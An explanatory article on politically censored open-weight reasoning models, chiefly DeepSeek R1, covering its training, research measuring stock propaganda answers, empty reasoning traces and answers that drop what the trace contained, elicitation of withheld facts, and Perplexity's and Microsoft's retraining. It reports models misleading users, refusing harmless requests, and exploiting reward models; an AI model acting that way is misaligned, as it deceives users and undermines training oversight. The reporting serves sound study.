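# Retraining released reasoning models: content restrictions, origins and trust

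## Open weights, reasoning models and further training

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that other people can download, run and alter them, and release the result under a new name. Several companies have done this with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (the reasoning trace) before giving a final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 refused many questions that are politically sensitive in China, or gave stock answers to them. Later that year, Perplexity, a search company, released R1 1776 and Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, both versions of R1 retrained to answer these questions. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. R1 and K2.5 are the starting models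 in these cases, and the models made from them are derived models.

### What a download contains

A model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to dials that an algorithm turns during training until the model predicts text well. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The weights determine those probabilities and stay fixed once training ends, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A downloaded copy therefore keeps behaving the same way unless its owner changes it.

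Someone who uses GPT or Claude through an app doesn't have the weights. The user's text goes to the company's servers, and the company decides which version of the model replies, what instructions it receives beforehand and which filters check the exchange. DeepSeek runs such a filter on its own service. Software checks each query against a list of keywords, and if one matches, a second model reviews the conversation against a set of safety standards, including compliance with local policies and laws. The service can then retract the answer. The downloadable weights don't include this system, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that describes the model, advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar one.

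A release also cannot be undone. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made. A developer who finds a flaw cannot make other people install the repaired weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that, for this reason, companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws.

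Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it was made, though researchers disagree about how much that requires. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence and described the training at length, but it did not release the training data, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. Outsiders therefore can't look up which training examples led R1 to avoid a topic.

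### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly. All later training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model responds to questions and requests.

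DeepSeek first ran an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them, mainly on whether the final result was right. The training algorithm then compared every score with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

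If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. A further term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

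R1 itself went through four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected a few thousand worked examples and trained the pretrained model on them. Many came from R1-Zero. The company kept traces that reached a correct answer in a readable format, and then had human annotators and another of its models rewrite them in a more natural style.
2. A round of reinforcement learning followed, with the same kind of scoring as R1-Zero and an extra reward for staying in one language.
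3. The resulting model wrote several answers to each of a large set of reasoning prompts, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself, and took part of these from the data it had used for its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3. Training on this set started afresh from DeepSeek-V3-Base. What the first two stages contributed to R1 therefore reached it through the examples.
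4. A last round of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. Here two further models, called reward models, supplied scores where no program could check the answer. DeepSeek trained the one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its own guidelines.

In the last stage, the helpfulness score depended only on the final answer, while the safety score also covered the reasoning trace. DeepSeek used these preference-based scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model began to exploit weaknesses in the reward models. Even so, the stage changed how R1 answers far more than how well it reasons. Its AIME score rose from 78.1% to 79.8%, while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges which of two answers is better, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

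Training can shape a model's behaviour on politically sensitive topics at several of these points. The pretraining text may already favour one view or leave things out. Somebody chose the answers to the factual questions in the third stage, and a reward model in the fourth can mark a frank answer as unsafe. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code seems a much less likely source, since the reward there depends almost entirely on a correct result. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek's models, leaves open whether the constraints come from the pretraining text, later training or filters.

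*R1dacted* (2025) offers some evidence that R1's censorship comes from its own post-training. It collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and put them to DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same pretrained model. V3 gave a stock answer favourable to China on 1,296 of them and refused 48, about 13% in total. If pretraining alone caused the censorship, V3 should have censored most of them too. The evidence is weaker than the 13% figure suggests, because choosing prompts that R1 censors biases the comparison against R1, and V3 had been through post-training of its own. The comparison also can't separate the effects of R1's third and fourth training stages.

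Whichever stage is responsible, the result is in the weights. Lin argues that post-training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and is not the detachable filter around a neutral core that people commonly picture. A later developer therefore has no separate component to delete.

This post-training was fairly cheap. DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero, the supervised data and R1 cost $294,000 in total, assuming $2 for an hour on one chip. That excludes pretraining, which a company that starts from a downloaded model doesn't have to pay for.

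### Ways to modify a released model

The most common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer collects prompts, pairs each with the answer it wants and continues training on the pairs. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

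The loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. For example, a question about Beijing in June 1989 might have the target answer "The army fired on protesters", with each word counted as one token. If the model gives the five words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the terms in natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61, 2.30, 0.22 and 0.69, and the loss is about 5.5. The least expected word, "fired", contributes most. If training raises its probability to 0.6, the loss falls to about 3.7.

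Since the probabilities for any position add up to 1, a higher probability for "The" as the first word leaves less for "Sorry" or any other word that might open a refusal. When the target for a reasoning model includes a reasoning trace, the trace's tokens count in the sum too, and they can easily outnumber the answer's. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged more than 5,000 tokens each.

Continued pretraining applies the same loss to whole documents instead of prompt-answer pairs. Developers use it to add knowledge of, for example, a language or technical field. It usually needs much more text than supervised fine-tuning, and it gives less direct control over how the model replies.

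In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and the developer supplies a way to score them, as in the second and fourth stages of R1's training. The method suits tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. Its weakness is that a model can learn to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

Other methods change the model without training it on new examples. A developer can edit the weights directly, or edit the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes text. Typically, the developer finds a pattern in the activations that accompanies refusals and removes it, either each time the model runs or permanently by editing the weights.

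Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design. The simplest method is to average each weight across the models. The merged model may have some of the abilities of each. It also has more than one starting model, which makes its origins harder to describe.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Even the 4-bit version is far too large for a home computer. Quantization also rounds the weights, which can slightly change the model's behaviour.

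Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage and released them as distilled versions of R1. Their weights derive from Qwen and Llama, but much of their reasoning style comes from R1. A model can also learn from another's outputs unintentionally. DeepSeek found that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly.

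### Open-weight models in late 2026

The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, on 17 July 2026 and called it the largest open-weight model in the world. The evaluation company Vals AI ranked K3 second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. In the announcement on its Kimi site, Moonshot describes it as a version of K3 post-trained with far more computing power, so here the original developer further trained its own released model. The weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

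K3.1 Pro comes closer to the best closed models on some measures than on others. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so near the top before. In Agent Arena, which ranks models by signals such as complaints and corrections in real work sessions, K3.1 Pro was first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall.

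American developers such as OpenAI and Google also publish weights, but they keep their most capable models on their own servers. Downloads reflect this. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. Researchers have also shifted toward Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 60.5% of scientific papers relying on a single open-weight model family used a Chinese one.

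A company that wants its own model but can't or won't pay for pretraining therefore has good reason to start from a Chinese one, as Cursor did. The company then inherits the effects of the model's earlier post-training along with its abilities. The DeepSeek audit uses the term "censorship leakage" for one possible consequence, in which restrictions made for China's regulated media reach users of other companies' products without their knowledge.

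## What a built-in content restriction is

A built-in content restriction is a limit on what a model will say that is stored in its weights, so it remains when someone runs the model on their own computer. R1's handling of Chinese politics is the best-studied example. Such restrictions are hard to count because a missing answer can also come from a filter around the model or from a safety rule that nearly all developers share, and because a model can omit information without refusing to answer.

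### Weights and filters

Early users of DeepSeek encountered a filter and a built-in restriction at about the same time. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes the online service deleting its own answers to questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The service's filter caused those deletions. The same article mentions a user who ran a DeepSeek model locally, without the filter, and still got official propaganda lines, which came from the model's weights.

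*DeepSeek-R1* reports safety test results for R1 with and without the service's risk control system. Its results for other companies' models include whatever filters surround those models. Comparing R1's bare weights with a closed model therefore means comparing a model alone with a model plus any filters around it.

The filter still applies when requests go through an API, the interface that other programs use to reach a company's model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025. Four requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned a blank reply. The error message can't be R1's own output. For the other 634 topics, the data don't show whether the weights or the service shaped the reply. To study the built-in restriction alone, a researcher has to run the weights on other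 hardware or use a host that adds no filter.

*R1dacted* describes R1 as the first known model to show this kind of political censorship when run privately. Earlier reports were mostly about web chatbots.

### Local and global censorship

*R1dacted* sorts restrictions by comparing R1 with a reference set of models such as OpenAI's o1, Gemini and Llama. Global censorship covers topics that R1 and the reference models all refuse, such as instructions for making explosives, sexual material about children and methods for breaking into computer systems. Local censorship means that R1 refuses a question, or answers it inaccurately, in line with its developer's policies, while the reference models answer it.

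A prompt's subject doesn't show whether a refusal comes from local censorship or ordinary safeguards. The researchers found an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics. R1 censored a large share of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83%. Many of the prompts were harmful in themselves and only incidentally linked to China. One asked for hacking methods, and every model tested refused it. A retrained R1 could therefore lose all its local censorship and still refuse most of these prompts. If it answered all of them, it would probably have lost ordinary safeguards too.

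The researchers therefore built a new set of prompts. They started with 1,965 articles that had been removed from the Chinese internet and preserved by China Digital Times, a bilingual news organisation. From these and other material on its site, they listed 96 categories of people, events and subjects. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about them, and the researchers took more questions from two collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, each containing about 85 million posts. They dropped any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe or harmful. They then gave the rest to R1 and kept the roughly 10,030 it censored, all in English. Of these, 45.1% came from Reddit, 44.6% from Twitter and 10.3%, or about 1,030, from GPT-4o. R1 therefore censored nearly nine in ten of the questions GPT-4o wrote.

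This set was built to include only questions that R1 censors, so it can be used to test other models but not to measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories, and more than 90% of them in 86. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign of 1958 to 1962 that ended in famine.

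When the 10,030 prompts were translated, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The restriction therefore isn't tied to a list of English or Chinese words, though it is weaker in languages that probably had less weight in R1's post-training.

The method assumes that the reference models are less restricted than the target on the topic, which isn't always true. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, like R1, refuses political content with negligible malicious intent. If a model in the reference set refuses a harmless political question, the filter discards the question as a case of global censorship, but the fact that several models share a restriction doesn't prove it is justified. American models can also show the same slant as Chinese ones. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds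 that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. A model can pick up this slant from Chinese training text without any decision by its developer, so a slanted answer doesn't prove that anyone trained it in deliberately.

Local censorship also depends on more than a request's topic. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) varied both what a request asked for and its political direction. Chinese-developed models refused requests for help mobilising people far more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even if the planned activity was lawful, nonviolent and supportive of the government. But criticism alone was often enough to trigger a refusal, as the models refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to set off collective action.

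### Stock answers and open refusals

Of R1's censored replies to the 10,030 prompts, 97.3% were stock answers favourable to China and 2.7% were open refusals. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 wrote a paragraph asserting that Taiwan has always belonged to China and that reunification will come, but gave no history of the movement. When asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, it apologised and said it could not answer.

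A test that searches replies for apologies would therefore find about 270 of the 10,030 cases. Users who get an open refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but those who don't know the subject may mistake a stock answer for a real reply.

Researchers have found the same mixture in other Chinese models. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. The gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the models' general quality explains only part of them. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the study covered nine models, and the Chinese ones refused 30% to 60% of the questions, while the Western ones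 refused 0% to 3%. These rates can't be compared with the 2.7% for R1, because that figure is a share of replies already known to be censored.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's status, calls complete refusals "hard" censorship and evasive replies "soft" censorship. A factual falsehood goes further than evasion because it leaves the user believing something untrue.

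### Empty reasoning traces

In both forms of censored reply in the *R1dacted* set, R1 opened its reasoning trace, closed it at once without writing anything in it, and gave the stock answer or refusal. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, call this thought suppression. They measured it on R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1, after searching with an automated crawler for topics that the model refuses.

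The researchers took 300 of the model's responses, 150 refusals and 150 other responses. The trace was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. That works out to about 144 refusals and 96 other responses with an empty trace.

Some of those 96 were harmless replies of three sentences or fewer, which may have needed little reasoning. Others were longer answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official positions. *R1dacted* would count these longer answers as censored, so an empty trace may be a better sign of censorship than of refusal. Rager and colleagues don't report how many replies were of each kind, so their figures don't show how much better it is.

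They also tested whether an empty trace causes refusals by forcing one on 100 harmless queries that the model normally answered. The model refused three, including a question about types of tea and where they come from. If an empty trace caused refusals, the model should have refused far more of the 100.

A second measurement looked for a weaker effect. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Rager and colleagues compared the logits of "Sorry", which often opens a refusal, and "Okay" at the start of the answer. Writing $\ell$ for a logit, they computed

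$$S = \frac{\ell_{\text{empty}}(\text{Sorry}) - \ell_{\text{empty}}(\text{Okay})}{\ell_{\text{full}}(\text{Sorry}) - \ell_{\text{full}}(\text{Okay})}$$

where "empty" and "full" refer to the trace before the answer. The result was 3.43, with a spread of 1.21, and they conclude that an empty trace makes refusal more likely even for harmless questions. This follows only if "Sorry" has the higher logit in both conditions. A gap that grows from 1 to 3.43 gives $S = 3.43$, but so does a gap that goes from −1 to −3.43, and in that case "Sorry" has become less likely. The three refusals in 100 are easier to interpret.

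*R1dacted* tested the opposite change on R1 itself. When the researchers made R1 begin an ordinary reasoning trace, it fully answered 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts. Of the 215 failures, 13 were open refusals, and in the other 202 R1 wrote a trace but still declined to answer. Together, the experiments suggest that R1 has learned the empty trace and the approved reply as one sequence for certain topics, because beginning an ordinary trace usually prevents the approved reply and an empty trace on an unrelated topic has little effect.

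The two studies used different models. In *R1dacted*'s test, the 70B model that Rager and colleagues studied censored only 0.15% of the 10,030 prompts. Their crawler also found refusals on crime, medical advice and other matters unrelated to China. The 96% and 60% figures may therefore not hold for the full R1 on political questions.

### Traces that differ from the answers

A reader can't compare an empty trace with the answer. When R1 does write a trace, its answer can differ from it, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* set out to measure this difference. The paper took its 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive and asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, it used 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires and that year's Nobel Prize in Physics.

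Apart from the 12 topics with an error or a blank reply, every trace contained at least one word from the topic. The audit then gave each answer a relevance score:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the trace}} \times 100$$

Seventy-two answers, about 11%, scored zero, meaning that R1's trace included the topic but its answer used none of the topic's words. None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero. Most of the 72 involved criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Law enforcement, politics and history had the highest rates of zero scores, while science and the environment had none.

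The score is crude and can err in either direction. An answer that discusses a protest under another name gets zero, and an answer that repeats the topic's name but misrepresents the event gets a high score. R1's answers may therefore have left out what its traces contained more or less often than 11% of the time.

The audit fed each trace to DeepSeek-V3 to see which content disappeared, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. The word "government" appeared less often in R1's answer than in V3's on 77 general topics, and more often on 29. On topics about particular events, V3 used the word "transparency" in 52 cases where R1 didn't. R1 more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the party newspaper *People's Daily*. This part of the evidence is weaker because V3 has its own habits and some censorship, and words like "innovation" are also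 common in Chinese writing that isn't propaganda.

The audit's results also seem inconsistent with those of *R1dacted*, which found empty traces and stock answers on nearly all sensitive prompts, in Chinese as well as English. *R1dacted* found these high rates in R1 itself and almost no censorship in the distilled models, so the audit's suggestion that the higher rates came from testing distilled models with stricter moderation can't be right. The wording of the prompts is a more likely cause, though neither study tested this. A request to comment on a social issue invites general remarks, and many of the audit's topics, in areas such as public health, education and business, are milder than a direct question about Tiananmen.

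### Suppressed or missing knowledge

A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the facts or because it learned to withhold them. Retraining has to supply any facts the model never learned, but if the model is withholding them, retraining only has to change how it responds.

The traces in the audit already suggest that R1 has learned more than it includes in its answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested directly for this kind of withheld information, mainly in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with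 the lowest scores, used ten to tune their methods and tested on the other 90.

To establish what a full answer would contain, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times. They extracted the individual facts, had Gemini 3 Flash check them and kept those that appeared in at least three answers, which left more than 1,500. Each tested model then answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash marked which facts each answer mentioned and which it contradicted, and gave the answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The table shows the averages for single answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the May 2025 update of R1.

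| Model and prompt | Honesty score | Facts mentioned | Answers with a falsehood | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 42.1 | 48.3% | 36.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with reasoning | 14.2 | 13.3% | 44.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, shown truthful answers on other subjects | 76.9 | 74.4% | 13.1% | 7.0% |
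| DeepSeek-R1-0528, prompted to write as an unbiased AI | 82.6 | 61.8% | 5.6% | 4.6% |

On these questions the Chinese models stated falsehoods more often than they refused, partly because of how the questions were selected. The selection took the questions with Qwen3-32B's lowest accuracy scores, and because a false answer scored 0 and a refusal 50, it favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely. The percentages therefore describe Qwen3-32B's worst subjects, not its replies about China in general. R1's answers were not used to select the questions, yet it did worse than Qwen3-32B. Nearly half of R1's answers neither refused nor contradicted a known fact, but R1 mentioned only 14.8% of the facts overall, so many of those answers must have left out most of the important facts.

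The same model sometimes correctly answered a question that it usually answered falsely. On average, a single answer from Qwen3-32B contained 48.3% of the facts. Over ten answers to the same question, it stated 74.2% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. A model that lacked the facts could hardly state them in some answers and deny them in others.

For R1, the evidence comes from changing the prompt. When the prompt began with 16 truthful answers R1 had given to unrelated general questions, the share of facts it got right over ten attempts rose from 26.1% to 92.0%. The examples contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the facts must have come from R1's weights. Asking R1 to write as an unbiased AI raised the share to 86.7%. This is weaker evidence, because such a prompt might encourage a model to invent criticism of China, while answers to general questions do not.

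Fine-tuning also worked. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, and the share of facts it got right over ten attempts rose from 26.5% to 73.2%. Training on ordinary chat examples also made its answers somewhat more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues think any further training may partly undo the censorship, although training on the same chat questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made the model less honest.

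The models could also recognise their own false answers. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B its earlier answers as though another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. It flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the truthful ones. The figures for GPT-4.1 mini, which has no comparable restriction, were 89.8% and 6.1%. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found a similar result for political requests. Three Chinese-developed models correctly classified 95.2% of mild criticism as unlikely to mobilise anyone, although Chinese-developed models often refuse to help write it. The refusals don't seem to result from mistaking criticism for a call to protest.

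No method brought out every fact. Even after the 16 examples, R1 never mentioned 4.4% of them, which may be missing from its weights or better hidden. Some of its answers still contained falsehoods. The test counts only facts that GPT-4.1 mini knows, so it can't detect gaps that the two models share.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro knew about cyberattacks by removing material about them from its training before publishing the weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

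If a model really lacks an ability, no prompt can bring it out, and a later developer would have to train it in. But Moonshot's cuts removed only a small part of the ability to find and exploit software flaws. That ability draws on general programming skill, which the company was trying hard to improve. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Political facts may be easier to leave out, since a model can't work out from general skill who took part in a protest, but the Chinese models tested so far contain most of those facts.

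### What the Chinese rules require

The most detailed rules are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard lists 31 types of risk in training data and output. Many, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and the promotion of terrorism, would be familiar to developers anywhere. Others are political, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the "national image" and the undermining of national unity.

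The standard covers the model as well as the service around it. At least 90% of a sample of the model's output must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines this output as text taken directly from the model without further processing, so a filter alone can't satisfy the rule. It suggests several measures, including fine-tuning on examples that annotators have labelled for safety. Developers must also filter all their training data, and may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The rules therefore call for suppressing some content in the model and leaving some out of its training data.

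The rules also limit refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. The recommended tests include at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and the second group has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer whose model must answer questions about the political system without harming the national image has an obvious reason to train it to give approved answers. That would fit R1's tendency to give stock answers rather than refuse.

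R1 came out in January 2025, before this standard existed. A 2024 document, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, already called for a keyword library and a bank of questions to refuse. Neither document proves what DeepSeek did when it trained R1.

The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' overview of the Chinese rules. But the standard's introduction describes it as supporting the government's registration of AI services, and registration is compulsory before a public launch. CEIAS counts 611 registered services by November 2025. The standard applies to companies that offer AI services to the public. It doesn't require them to put political restrictions into weights for download abroad, but a company that publishes the same model it runs in China passes the restrictions on.

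## How a restriction is trained out or altered

Perplexity and Microsoft removed R1's political restrictions by fine-tuning it on new answers to the kinds of question it censored. They got their questions and answers in different ways, and Microsoft also trained its model to refuse some requests that R1 accepts. Other researchers have reduced censorship without writing any answers, by changing a model's activations while it runs or by removing some of its weights.

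### Perplexity's recipe for R1 1776

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025, a month after R1 came out. Its AI team wrote that it couldn't use R1's reasoning ability without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship, as eWeek reported. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of how it collected prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, adds what it did with them. The steps were:

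1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors.
2. Perplexity used the list to build a multilingual classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to concern one of these topics.
3. The company searched user prompts for those the classifier flagged with high confidence. It used only prompts whose authors had explicitly agreed to training, and dropped any that contained personal information. This left 40,000 prompts in several languages.
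4. It produced a factual answer to each prompt, with a reasoning trace in R1's usual style.
5. It fine-tuned R1 on the resulting pairs, using Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 training software.

That averages about 133 prompts per topic, though the prompts were probably spread unevenly, since users ask about some topics far more than others.

The classifier sorted prompts by topic, not by how R1 replied to them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* says the 40,000 prompts had triggered censored responses, but the passage Neowin quotes mentions only the classifier. R1 may therefore have already answered some of them properly.

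Finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the biggest challenges, according to The Decoder, and Perplexity hasn't disclosed where they came from. If Perplexity's 40,000 examples were as long as DeepSeek's, which averaged more than 5,000 tokens, they would total about 200 million tokens. Human writers could hardly have produced that much in a month, so a language model probably wrote most of it.

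### From the topic list to a training example

Perplexity illustrated roughly what the training had to change by asking how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. According to eWeek, R1 made no financial prediction and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. Perplexity hasn't said whether it also trained on this question, but if it did, the recipe would have handled it roughly as follows.

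Taiwan's status would be on almost any list of 300 topics censored in China. The question is mainly about finance, so the classifier would have to identify it by the mention of independence. A question only about how a blockade would affect chip supplies might score lower, and Perplexity kept only the confident matches. The selection therefore favours prompts that name a sensitive subject outright, and it probably misses some ordinary business questions where censorship spoils the answer.

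If the user had agreed to training and the prompt contained no personal information, Perplexity would then need a target response. A suitable trace might start with Nvidia's dependence on Taiwanese factories, then cover the ways China could react to a declaration of independence and how investors would respond to each. The answer would summarise those risks.

Fine-tuning on this example makes the model more likely to answer the question with the financial reasoning, and so less likely to produce the empty trace and the paragraph on China's claim. The example contains no general rule about how to discuss Taiwan. Perplexity relied on the model to generalise from thousands of such examples to other questions.

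### Why the examples include reasoning traces

Suppose a developer trained R1 on frank answers but left the reasoning traces empty, as they usually are when R1 censors. If the loss included the traces, training would make empty ones more likely, and the model might learn to answer frankly but without the reasoning that Perplexity wanted to use. If the loss excluded the traces, the model would still begin with an empty trace when used, and the old stock answer might well follow.

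A full trace in the target changes the habit at its first step. Let $q$ be the probability that the model begins an ordinary trace on a sensitive question, $a$ the probability of a full answer after an ordinary trace, and $b$ the probability of a full answer after an empty one. Then

$$P(\text{full answer}) = q\,a + (1 - q)\,b$$

When *R1dacted* made R1 begin an ordinary trace on prompts it had censored, $a$ was about 0.98. R1 had censored all of these prompts without that help, typically after an empty trace, so $q$ and $b$ are both close to 0. Raising $q$ to 0.95 would give full answers to about 93% of the prompts even if the training changed nothing else. This assumes that traces the model begins by itself work as well as forced ones.

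Most of the change in $q$ depends on the first token of the trace. Every training example with a full trace pushes that token in the same direction, while later tokens differ from one example to the next. This may partly explain why 40,000 examples could change the behaviour of a model with 671 billion weights. Imitating R1's style probably helped too, because training alters the weights less when the model already gives the target tokens high probability.

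### Microsoft's recipe for MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 on 17 April 2025. According to *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), the team collected and filtered keywords, turned them into questions, and translated the questions into various languages. It then used R1 and internal Microsoft models to generate answers and traces, which gave about 350,000 examples on blocked topics.

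Generating 20 questions for each of 1,750 keywords in each of ten languages, for example, would be enough to reach 350,000. Microsoft hasn't published the actual numbers.

The announcement shows that R1's censorship extended beyond direct questions about China. Asked for the pros and cons of population control, R1 wrote a paragraph praising the Chinese government's population policies. MAI-DS-R1 listed arguments on both sides and mentioned China's one-child policy as an example of coercion that backfired.

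R1 is a reasonable choice to write the new answers, even though it is the model that censors, because it has most of the facts, usually answers in full once it begins an ordinary trace, and produces traces in the right style. The risk is that some stock answers end up in the training data. Casademunt and colleagues' Qwen model became less honest after training on a DeepSeek model's ordinary chat answers. Hassan and colleagues don't explain how they got frank answers from R1, how they removed bad ones or what share came from the internal models.

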